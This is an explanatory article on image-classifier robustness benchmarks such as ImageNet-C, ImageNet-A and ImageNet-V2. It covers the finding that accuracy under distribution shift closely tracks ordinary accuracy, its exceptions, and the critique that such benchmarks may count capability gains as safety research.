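# Do image-robustness benchmarks measure safety or general capability? Accuracy under distribution shift and the safetywashing critique

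## What do tests on corrupted and hard natural images measure, and why were they called safety research?

Image-robustness benchmarks test how well an image classifier handles pictures unlike those it was trained on: blurred or noisy pictures, newly collected ones, and ones that an earlier classifier got wrong. Scores rose for years, and the people who built the best-known benchmarks described the work as a contribution to AI safety. Critics reply that the rise mostly shows better classifiers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for capability gains that pass as safety gains.

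### ImageNet and accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". The classifiers in this dispute are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Most of the examples come from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

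Researchers mostly use a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest on this subset. The contest began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Most papers report results on the validation images and call them the test set.

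Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the network's five highest guesses. Error is 100% minus accuracy. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won, then to 3.57% in 2015 with a network from the ResNet family, and to 2.25% in 2017. Claims of "superhuman" image recognition come from comparing such results with a trained person's error of about 5% on the same task.

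That comparison holds only for pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Write $p_0$ for the distribution that supplied the training data and $p^*$ for the one that supplies the pictures in use. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ on any distribution $p$ is

$$\text{acc}_p(f) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[f(x) = y],$$

the probability that the network's label for a picture $x$ matches the true label $y$. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is this quantity on new data from $p_0$. A distribution shift is any difference between $p_0$ and $p^*$, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on $p^*$. The ordinary ImageNet score estimates ID accuracy. A robustness benchmark is a particular choice of $p^*$, and a good deal depends on how its makers chose.

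### ImageNet-C: damage by algorithm

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. Each kind has five levels of severity, so the benchmark contains 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

| Category | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
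| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Their severity ranges from barely visible to strong enough to nearly destroy the picture.

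Hendrycks and Dietterich allow networks to train on ordinary ImageNet and other data, but they discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because a network trained on those will look more robust than it is. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur does not generalize to other blurs. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four separate corruptions, including speckle noise and lens spatter.

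Corruption robustness, in their definition, is the classifier's expected accuracy over a set $C$ of corruption functions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big].$$

It is an average over damage that has nothing to do with the particular network. To turn this into a score they use the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type of damage is the network's total error over the five severities, divided by AlexNet's total on the same images, and mCE is the mean over the 15 types:

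$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}^f_c .$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error corrects for how difficult each corruption is. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and without the correction the hardest corruptions would dominate the mean. Suppose AlexNet's five error rates on fog add up to 3.0 and a newer network's add up to 2.1. The newer network then has a corruption error of 70% on fog. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any other baseline would also work.

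An mCE is therefore a comparison with AlexNet, not an error rate. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became a standard reference model, has an mCE of 76.7%, which means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the types of damage. The ratio varies with the type of damage, and for ResNet-50 it is 57% on brightness and 89% on frosted glass. SqueezeNet has a lower error than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but does worse on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 104.4%. Its worst result is under JPEG compression.

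Later researchers often drop the normalisation. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports plain mean accuracy over 19 corruptions (the main 15 and the four spare ones), so ImageNet-C numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Both versions of the score also weight all corruptions equally, whereas the definition weights each one by roughly how often it occurs in the world. mCE would therefore be a poor predictor of a model's error on images from a camera that is always in fog and never compresses them.

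### ImageNet-A: photographs that a classifier got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs, as described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, first released in July 2019. They downloaded a large number of labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist, DuckDuckGo and other sites, discarded those that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and kept 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes after human review. This method, which they call adversarial filtration, was meant to remove pictures that a network can get right through an accidental cue, such as a typical background.

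"Adversarial" is a slightly misleading word here, since no adversary is involved. These natural images are called adversarial only because somebody selected them for a classifier's failure. A network that gets 2% on ImageNet-A fails on 98% of a sample from which the easy cases had already been removed, so the score does not measure how often it would fail on photographs outside the laboratory. ResNet-50's own low score is almost guaranteed, because the images were chosen for its errors.

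The failures carry over to other networks. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from ResNet-50, scores around 2%. Vision transformers, which do not use convolutions as the older networks do, score higher but still low. The small version of one such model, DeiT, reaches 19.0%, and the base version reaches 28.2%. Different networks apparently share weaknesses that ordinary ImageNet accuracy does not reveal.

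Most of the methods that robustness researchers had proposed did little to raise the score. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the baseline ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. Training on images with the texture of paintings, which had greatly improved results on synthetic corruptions, added 0.13 points. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, lowered the score to 1.68%. The best data-augmentation method, which pastes patches of one training image into another, reached 7.3%. Pre-training on the full ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled images, gave 11.41%, and a deeper network with better building blocks reached 22.4% without any extra data. Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded that better architectures were a promising path to robustness. A critic can read the same results as a sign that the score rises with the changes that make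 a classifier better in general.

### Re-collected images and optimised perturbations

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images, by repeating ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. They used Flickr photographs from a similar upload period and gave crowd workers the same instructions. Every network they tested was less accurate on the new images, and the best network's accuracy fell from about 83% to 72%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people do about equally well on both sets. They class ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A as natural shifts, because the photographs are unmodified, and ImageNet-C as a synthetic one.

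The other test is an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a picture in many small steps, each in a direction that raises the network's error, and after every step forces the result back inside a tight limit on how far any pixel may move. In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

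where $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, $\theta$ the network's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the operation that pulls the picture back to within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$. The limit can be very small. Taori and colleagues allow a change of at most 2 on a scale of 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice.

The word "robustness" tends to blur the difference between PGD and the image collections. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A are fixed files, the same for every network, whereas PGD computes new inputs against the network under test, so a better network faces a new attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this distinction in 2019, when they contrasted average performance under generic damage with worst-case performance under damage tailored to the classifier.

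### The original safety case

The argument that robustness is a safety problem predates these benchmarks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) aimed to move the discussion from superintelligence to problems that researchers could work on immediately. It focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and listed "robustness to distributional shift" as one of five problems.

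Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their running example. If it was trained on factory floors, it may use harsh chemicals that damage an office, and if it has never encountered a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. They worry more about such a system's confidence in its mistakes than about the mistakes themselves. A medical classifier can return a wrong diagnosis with so much confidence that nobody sends the case to a doctor for review. A safety check that relies on a trained network, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can fail without warning. They therefore want a system to perform well often on the test distribution $p^*$, and to recognize when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or call for human help.

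Accuracy on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A is relevant to the requirement that a model perform well, but not to the requirement that it recognize when it may be wrong. This seems to me the weakest part of the connection between the 2016 argument and the benchmarks that followed, because the argument depended mostly on the danger of silent failure.

"Natural Adversarial Examples", which introduced ImageNet-A, narrowed the gap by also testing whether a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It also introduced a companion set, ImageNet-O, for testing whether a network can flag objects that belong to none of its classes.

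The papers that introduced the two benchmarks make the safety claim briefly and with little argument. Hendrycks and Dietterich write in their abstract that ImageNet-C shows "which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". The July 2018 version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, already used this phrase. *Natural Adversarial Examples* closes by calling performance under distribution shift an important aim "as models are deployed in increasingly precarious real-world environments". Both papers identify a kind of failure and propose a test for it, and their experiments measure classification errors, not accidents.

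Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) make the argument more fully in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They divide the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Under robustness, they ask for systems that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swan" events, which are rare shocks with very large effects. Their best example is the stop sign, which can be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. Sometimes a driver should ignore it, as when a traffic officer holds it upside down or it is printed on a shirt. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and one error can kill somebody. They argue that more data had not solved the problem, since driving systems with petabytes of road recordings still failed on unusual scenes.

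Hendrycks and colleagues cite the robustness benchmarks of the day as a starting point and call for harsher ones, with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy and events that are hard even for people. They also say that ML safety research should focus on problems that can be expected to get worse as models become more capable, or that are likely to become harder for other reasons. They include robustness to rare events because future systems will work in larger and more connected environments. It is much less clear whether robustness to blur and snow qualifies.

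Recent papers still link distribution shift to safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists distributional change among its failure modes, but adds that a shift alone does not establish a failure. That depends on which features changed and whether the system's safety relies on them.

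Dan Hendrycks has worked on both sides of the dispute. He is the first author of the papers that introduced ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A and of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and he is the senior author of the 2024 critique by Ren and colleagues. Steven Basart, who shares first authorship of the critique, also worked on ImageNet-A. Ren and colleagues use robustness to distribution shift as their example of safety research that starts from the flaws of current systems, and they warn that problems chosen this way may not be distinct enough from general capability.

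When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, they compared how much accuracy successive networks lose on corrupted images (relative corruption error) and found almost no change from AlexNet to ResNet. They wrote that the improvements in mean corruption error (mCE) over those years were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements", although some newer and larger designs gained more on ImageNet-C than their clean accuracy would suggest. They took this as a reason to work on robustness directly, because better classifiers alone had not produced it.

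## How closely does accuracy on shifted images follow ordinary accuracy?

Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that progress on ImageNet-C was mostly progress in accuracy, but they were discussing one benchmark and a few generations of networks. Broader evidence began with a replication study motivated by a different concern.

### Rebuilding the old test sets

For almost ten years, researchers had tuned and compared classifiers on the same test images in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. This can inflate scores even if nobody trains on the test images, because people keep the design choices that happen to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new CIFAR-10 test images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and saw accuracy fall by 4 to 10 points. In 2019 they added new ImageNet test images, called ImageNet-V2,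 and reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress in the field.

If reuse had caused the drop, the newest networks should have suffered most, since they came at the end of the longest chain of tuning. They suffered least. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of classifier fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking barely changed either. AlexNet was 64th on the old ImageNet test and 64th on the new one, and the network that had come first came third. Recht and colleagues could summarise the whole relation in two formulas, with accuracies in percent:

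$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \ \ (\text{CIFAR-10}), \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \ \ (\text{ImageNet}).$$

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of competition on the old images had produced real improvement.

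Recht and colleagues also built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all with correct labels, varying how often crowd workers had picked the pictures as examples of their class. When an average of 73% of workers had picked each picture, the networks' average accuracy was 11.8 points below that on the original test. At 85% it was 3.2 points below, and at 93% it was 2.1 points above. This 14-point difference is about as large as the whole range of accuracy among the networks that came after AlexNet. The straight line held on all three versions, so the choice of pictures changed the line's height but barely affected the order of the networks. An accuracy on a shifted test therefore means little without other networks' results on the same pictures.

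### More networks and more kinds of shift

A rebuilt ImageNet is about the mildest shift there is. Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, which included several sets of unmodified photographs from other sources. One of these sets, ObjectNet, shows household and other objects in varied scenes, and two others consist of video frames. For each set, they computed ordinary accuracy only on the classes it shares with ImageNet, so that both accuracies refer to the same task.

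For each shifted test set, Taori and colleagues then fitted a line relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy across the 78 "standard" networks, those trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special attempt at robustness. The $r^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on the two video sets. They attributed the 0.83 partly to categories that match ImageNet's badly and partly to the set's small size (2,530 images). They concluded that newer architectures are not much more robust than their better ordinary accuracy would predict.

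An $r^2$ near 1 is weaker evidence of a close match than it sounds, because $r^2$ depends on how widely the networks' accuracies vary. These networks range from AlexNet to ones more than twenty points better, so small departures from the line barely lower $r^2$. The line is little help in predicting which of two networks with nearly equal accuracy will do better on shifted images. In the 2019 replication, the networks ranked first and fourth scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

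### The probit scale

A straight line fitted to accuracy scores can go below 0% or above 100%. The CIFAR-10 formula above predicts 0% accuracy on the new test for a classifier that scores 43% on the old one, although random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Researchers therefore stretch both axes near 0% and 100% before they fit the line.

The probit scale replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ with $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 90% to 95% is a longer step on this scale than going from 50% to 60%, which fits the experience that the last few points are the hardest to win. Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, which has nearly the same effect. The relation is then

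$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}}) + v .$$

The stretching matters most at the edges of the range. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted this relation to 50 ImageNet networks and found $u = 0.946$ and $v = -0.309$ for ImageNet-V2. The table shows the effect of the stretching by applying their line, and the 2019 formula in percent, to four classifiers that Recht and colleagues measured.

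| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, measured | Predicted by the line in percent | Predicted by the probit line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

Both lines fit the neural networks well. Fisher vectors, a technique from before neural networks dominated the field, fall far from the line fitted to percent accuracies but almost on the line fitted to probit-transformed accuracies.

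Recht and colleagues also gave a simple model in which the probit line comes out exactly. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the test set, and that every classifier has a single number $s$, its skill. The classifier gets a picture right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the pictures gives an accuracy of

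$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

so the probit of accuracy is a linear function of skill. Two test sets with different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give two linear functions of the same $s$, and eliminating $s$ leaves a straight line between them:

$$u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}} .$$

Harder images in the second set make $v$ negative, and a wider spread of difficulty makes $u$ smaller than 1. On this reading, ImageNet-V2 is moderately harder, and its images vary slightly more in difficulty.

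Recht and colleagues warn that this model is an illustration and should not be taken as the true explanation. But its one strong assumption, that a classifier has no robustness apart from its skill, is the one in dispute. Standard networks with the same skill score nearly the same on ImageNet-V2, whereas anyone who thinks robustness is a separate property must expect their scores to differ.

### What moves a network along the line

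Taori and colleagues studied networks that other people had already trained, so they could not vary one factor at a time. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for this purpose in *Accuracy on the Line*, the paper that gave the finding its name. For each pair of training source and shifted test, they followed three steps.

1. They trained many models on data from the same source, independently of each other, with different designs, training-set sizes, random seeds and training algorithms.
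2. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from that source (ID accuracy) and on data from the shifted one (OOD accuracy).
3. They plotted every model as a point, with the two accuracies on probit axes, and checked how close the points came to a line.

The models included neural networks of many designs and also older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression. Some of the fits:

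| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-10's labels | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered objects (the task is to estimate their pose) | The same with altered light and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
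| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras not used in training | 0.881 | 66 |

The wildlife figure covers only models pretrained on ImageNet. For the 63 models trained from scratch, $R^2$ was 0.536. Under some other shifts, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy has little or no relation to ordinary accuracy. However, Miller and colleagues found that the trend for each corruption was more linear on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark.

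They varied one factor at a time, using CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test. When they changed a model's size, its regularisation (the penalties that keep a model simple) or the settings of its training algorithm, the points stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. When they tested each network after every pass through the training data, the points moved up that line as training went on. Training on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 images moved the points down it. The pattern recurred on CINIC-10, fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images. So a large network stopped early and a small one trained to the end will do about equally well under one of these shifts if their ordinary accuracies match.

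Training on other data first may not change the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images. These networks did better on both the ordinary and the shifted test than models trained from scratch, but they fell on the same line. On wildlife photographs, however, the networks trained first on ImageNet followed a separate line.

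This is the strongest evidence for critics of robustness benchmarks. The usual ways to build a better classifier (more data from the same source, a better design, longer training) also raise the robustness score by a predictable amount, so a higher score is not evidence that anyone worked on robustness.

Miller and colleagues also proved that a linear relationship can arise in a simple setting. The data are two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, the probits of the two accuracies lie close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The proof requires this independence, and somebody who chose the direction with knowledge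 of the classifiers could break the relationship.

### A predictable gap is still a gap

The fitted lines above typically run below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal, though the rebuilt ImageNet test with the easiest pictures is an exception. On the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for fog on CIFAR-10, a network with 95% accuracy on clean images has about 87% in fog, so its errors rise from 5 in 100 to about 13 in 100. An $R^2$ of 0.99 means only that other networks with 95% accuracy on clean images will also have about 87% in fog.

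Miller and colleagues point out that the older theory of distribution shift did not anticipate this combination. Its guarantees have the form

$$|\text{acc}_{D}(f)-\text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D,D'),$$

where $d$ measures how far the two distributions lie apart. Such a bound pins down OOD accuracy only when it is nearly the same as ID accuracy. In the experiments OOD accuracy was very different from ID accuracy and yet almost fully determined by it. Nor can one blame the pictures for the gap on the rebuilt tests, given that people do about equally well on the old and new versions.

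Whether better networks are also more robust depends on whether one compares the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. Recht and colleagues read a slope above 1 as robustness that improves with accuracy. This is correct in points of accuracy, since AlexNet lost 12.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and PNASNet lost 10.7. But PNASNet's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, or by a factor of about 1.6, while AlexNet's rose from 43.5% to 56%, or by a factor of about 1.3. PNASNet is the better choice on either test, but relying on its ordinary score would lead someone to underestimate its error rate on ImageNet-V2 by a larger factor.

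### Estimating the gap without labels

To use the line for a new shift, one needs to know its slope and height, and for that one needs correct labels for the shifted pictures. Labels are often the expensive part, for instance when a hospital wants to know how a network will do on its own scans. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for neural networks. Define the agreement of two networks $h$ and $h'$ as the share of pictures to which they give the same label, right or wrong:

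$$\text{Agr}(h,h') = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\,[h(x)=h'(x)].$$

"Agreement-on-the-Line" (Baek et al., 2022) measured how often two networks make the same prediction, which requires no true labels. It plotted this agreement on shifted data against agreement on ordinary data for many pairs of networks, using probit axes. Wherever accuracy on shifted data followed a line when plotted against ordinary accuracy, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On ImageNet-V2 the slope was 0.946 for accuracy and 0.972 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.309 and −0.274.

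To estimate a network's accuracy on shifted images, one fits a line to the agreements, measures the network's accuracy on ordinary labelled data, and reads off the corresponding value. For a network with 76% on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts about 66% on ImageNet-V2, and the accuracy line, which one would not normally have, gives 64%. Where agreement followed a line, the method's average error was 2 points or less. The plot can also show when the estimate is unreliable, because agreement scattered in the cases where accuracy scattered, such as tissue slides from a new hospital ($R^2$ of 0.23 and 0.26).

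Accuracy on the line does not imply that agreement between models follows the same line. In fog, logistic regression and random forests lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement follows a different line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) aimed to adapt the method to large pre-trained models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ways to predict OOD performance without labels. In that comparison, a related method based on agreement reached rank correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set from another domain.

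### Tests on newer models and other tasks

Recent studies of image classifiers mostly confirm the trend, though with looser fits. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies computer-generated changes to images in gradual steps. Larger networks lost less accuracy under these changes because they were more accurate to begin with. Within the DeiT3 family, size and accuracy on the shifted images are negatively correlated (−0.358) after controlling for ordinary accuracy.

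Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto foreign backgrounds, such as a truck on the sea. Li tested 40 classifiers whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%. Accuracy on the pasted pictures correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.873 over all combinations of object and background, and at 0.928 on the combinations Li had selected as the hardest. On new photographs, the classifiers scored 6.6 points lower on the hardest combinations than on random ones. However, none of the pairs in which one classifier reliably led over all combinations (127 on the first set of photographs, 79 on the second) met Li's criterion for a reversal. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly summarizes the replication work as showing large absolute drops but stable rankings.

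The correlation is weaker in medical imaging. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested 44 models that read chest X-rays, using training data from one American source and test data from other hospitals. On probit axes, the correlations between scores on the original source and scores on three outside collections were 0.796, 0.785 and 0.832. The squared correlations are between 0.62 and 0.69, compared with 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, though the comparison is rough because the X-ray scores are AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The score on the original source still helps to choose a model, but it leaves about a third of the variation in outside scores unexplained. The agreement method ranked these models poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.320.

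Mahbub and Biswas also propose a score that measures how much more similar a network's outputs are for two images of the same class than for two random images. Across 27 ImageNet networks, the score still predicted shifted accuracy after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.662 on ImageNet-C and higher values on the other sets. A partial correlation describes only the variation in shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy leaves unexplained, which can be small.

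The evidence is thinner for vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models on 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, the models scored between 85.3% and 90.7% with clean images, and the worst kind of damage lowered each model's score by 26 to 34 points.

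Saxena and colleagues do not fit a line to shifted and clean accuracy, but their published figures allow a rough check. They report each model's average loss as a fraction of what the image contributes to its score. Converting these losses back to accuracy gives each model an average of between 82.5% and 89.0% over all 133 settings. These averages have a correlation of about 0.97 with clean accuracy, though a high correlation was expected because many of the settings barely lower accuracy. The correlation is only about 0.68 for accuracy in each model's worst setting. Nine models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference, but it is possible that ordinary accuracy predicts average robustness better than it predicts the worst failure.

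*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an apparent counterexample, a multimodal benchmark of 14 corruptions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. This evidence is second-hand, and it does not necessarily contradict the linear trend. If "robustness" there means the share of its accuracy that a model keeps under corruption, it can correlate only weakly with ordinary accuracy even when shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy.

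Multimodal models still do much worse on shifted images than on ordinary ones. In *OODBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 86.7% of questions correctly on ordinary images, 74.9% on one set of shifted images and 58.9% on a harder set. Google's Gemini scored 77.3% and 57.0% on the same two shifted sets.

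## When does the straight-line relation fail, and what explains it?

Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on rebuilt test sets and foggy images almost exactly, but it predicts very little about accuracy under some other shifts. Miller and colleagues reported both the straight-line relation and its exceptions. These exceptions matter for the safety question because they are cases where robustness could be separate from general ability.

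### A new hospital

The most striking exception comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from breast cancer patients. A model predicts whether the centre of a small square patch of a slide contains tumour tissue. The training patches come from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the shifted test patches come from 10 slides at another hospital, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Half of the patches in each test set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

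Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals score from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Accuracy at the training hospitals therefore cannot distinguish a useful model from one that is guessing. To find the source of the spread, they varied the training and fitted a line on probit axes for each variation.

| Training | $R^2$, single runs | $R^2$, averages over ten random seeds |
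| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using validation patches from the training hospitals | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using validation patches from a different hospital | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Patches with randomly altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Random variation between training runs is not the main cause of the poor fit, since averaging over ten runs did not improve it. Pretraining on ImageNet made the fit worse. Altering the colours of the training images, which imitates the differences between hospitals' stains, improved the fit most and also raised average accuracy at the new hospital. I think the most likely explanation is that models differ in how much they rely on the training hospitals' colours, and that this difference doesn't appear on the ordinary test because those colours are just as useful there. However,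 all the models trained on altered colours had fairly high accuracy on the ordinary test, so weaker ones might not fall on the same line.

The test set may be part of the problem, because its 85,054 patches come from only 10 slides, and patches from one slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and cats, filling a test set of 10,000 with altered copies of a limited number of originals per class. The straight-line fit had an $R^2$ of 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with hundreds. When they built the training set the same way, the fit was still fairly good (0.89) with only two originals per class.

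A flawed ordinary test can also obscure the straight-line relation. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and in an early version of the wildlife benchmark, pictures from one burst could end up in both the training set and the ordinary test set. Pretrained networks all scored high on that test, while their scores on new cameras varied widely. Splitting the pictures by date made the relation much clearer.

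### Gaussian noise and the shape of the data

The second exception is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel. On CIFAR-10 images with this noise, the line has an $R^2$ of only 0.44. Miller and colleagues could explain much of this failure with the same model of two Gaussian clouds they had used to show how a line can arise.

Let the two classes have their centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of each cloud, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and picks a class by the sign of the total. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, its accuracy on ordinary data satisfies

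$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}} .$$

The numerator is the average distance of the total from zero, and the denominator is how much the total varies from one example to the next. Noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction leaves the numerator alone and adds to the variation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}} .$$

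Dividing the first expression by the second gives

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})} = \sqrt{1+\frac{s^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}} .$$

All classifiers lie on one line only if this ratio is the same for all of them. The ratio is the same when the clouds are round, because then $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$ is a fixed multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$. If the clouds are stretched, the ratio depends on which directions a classifier uses.

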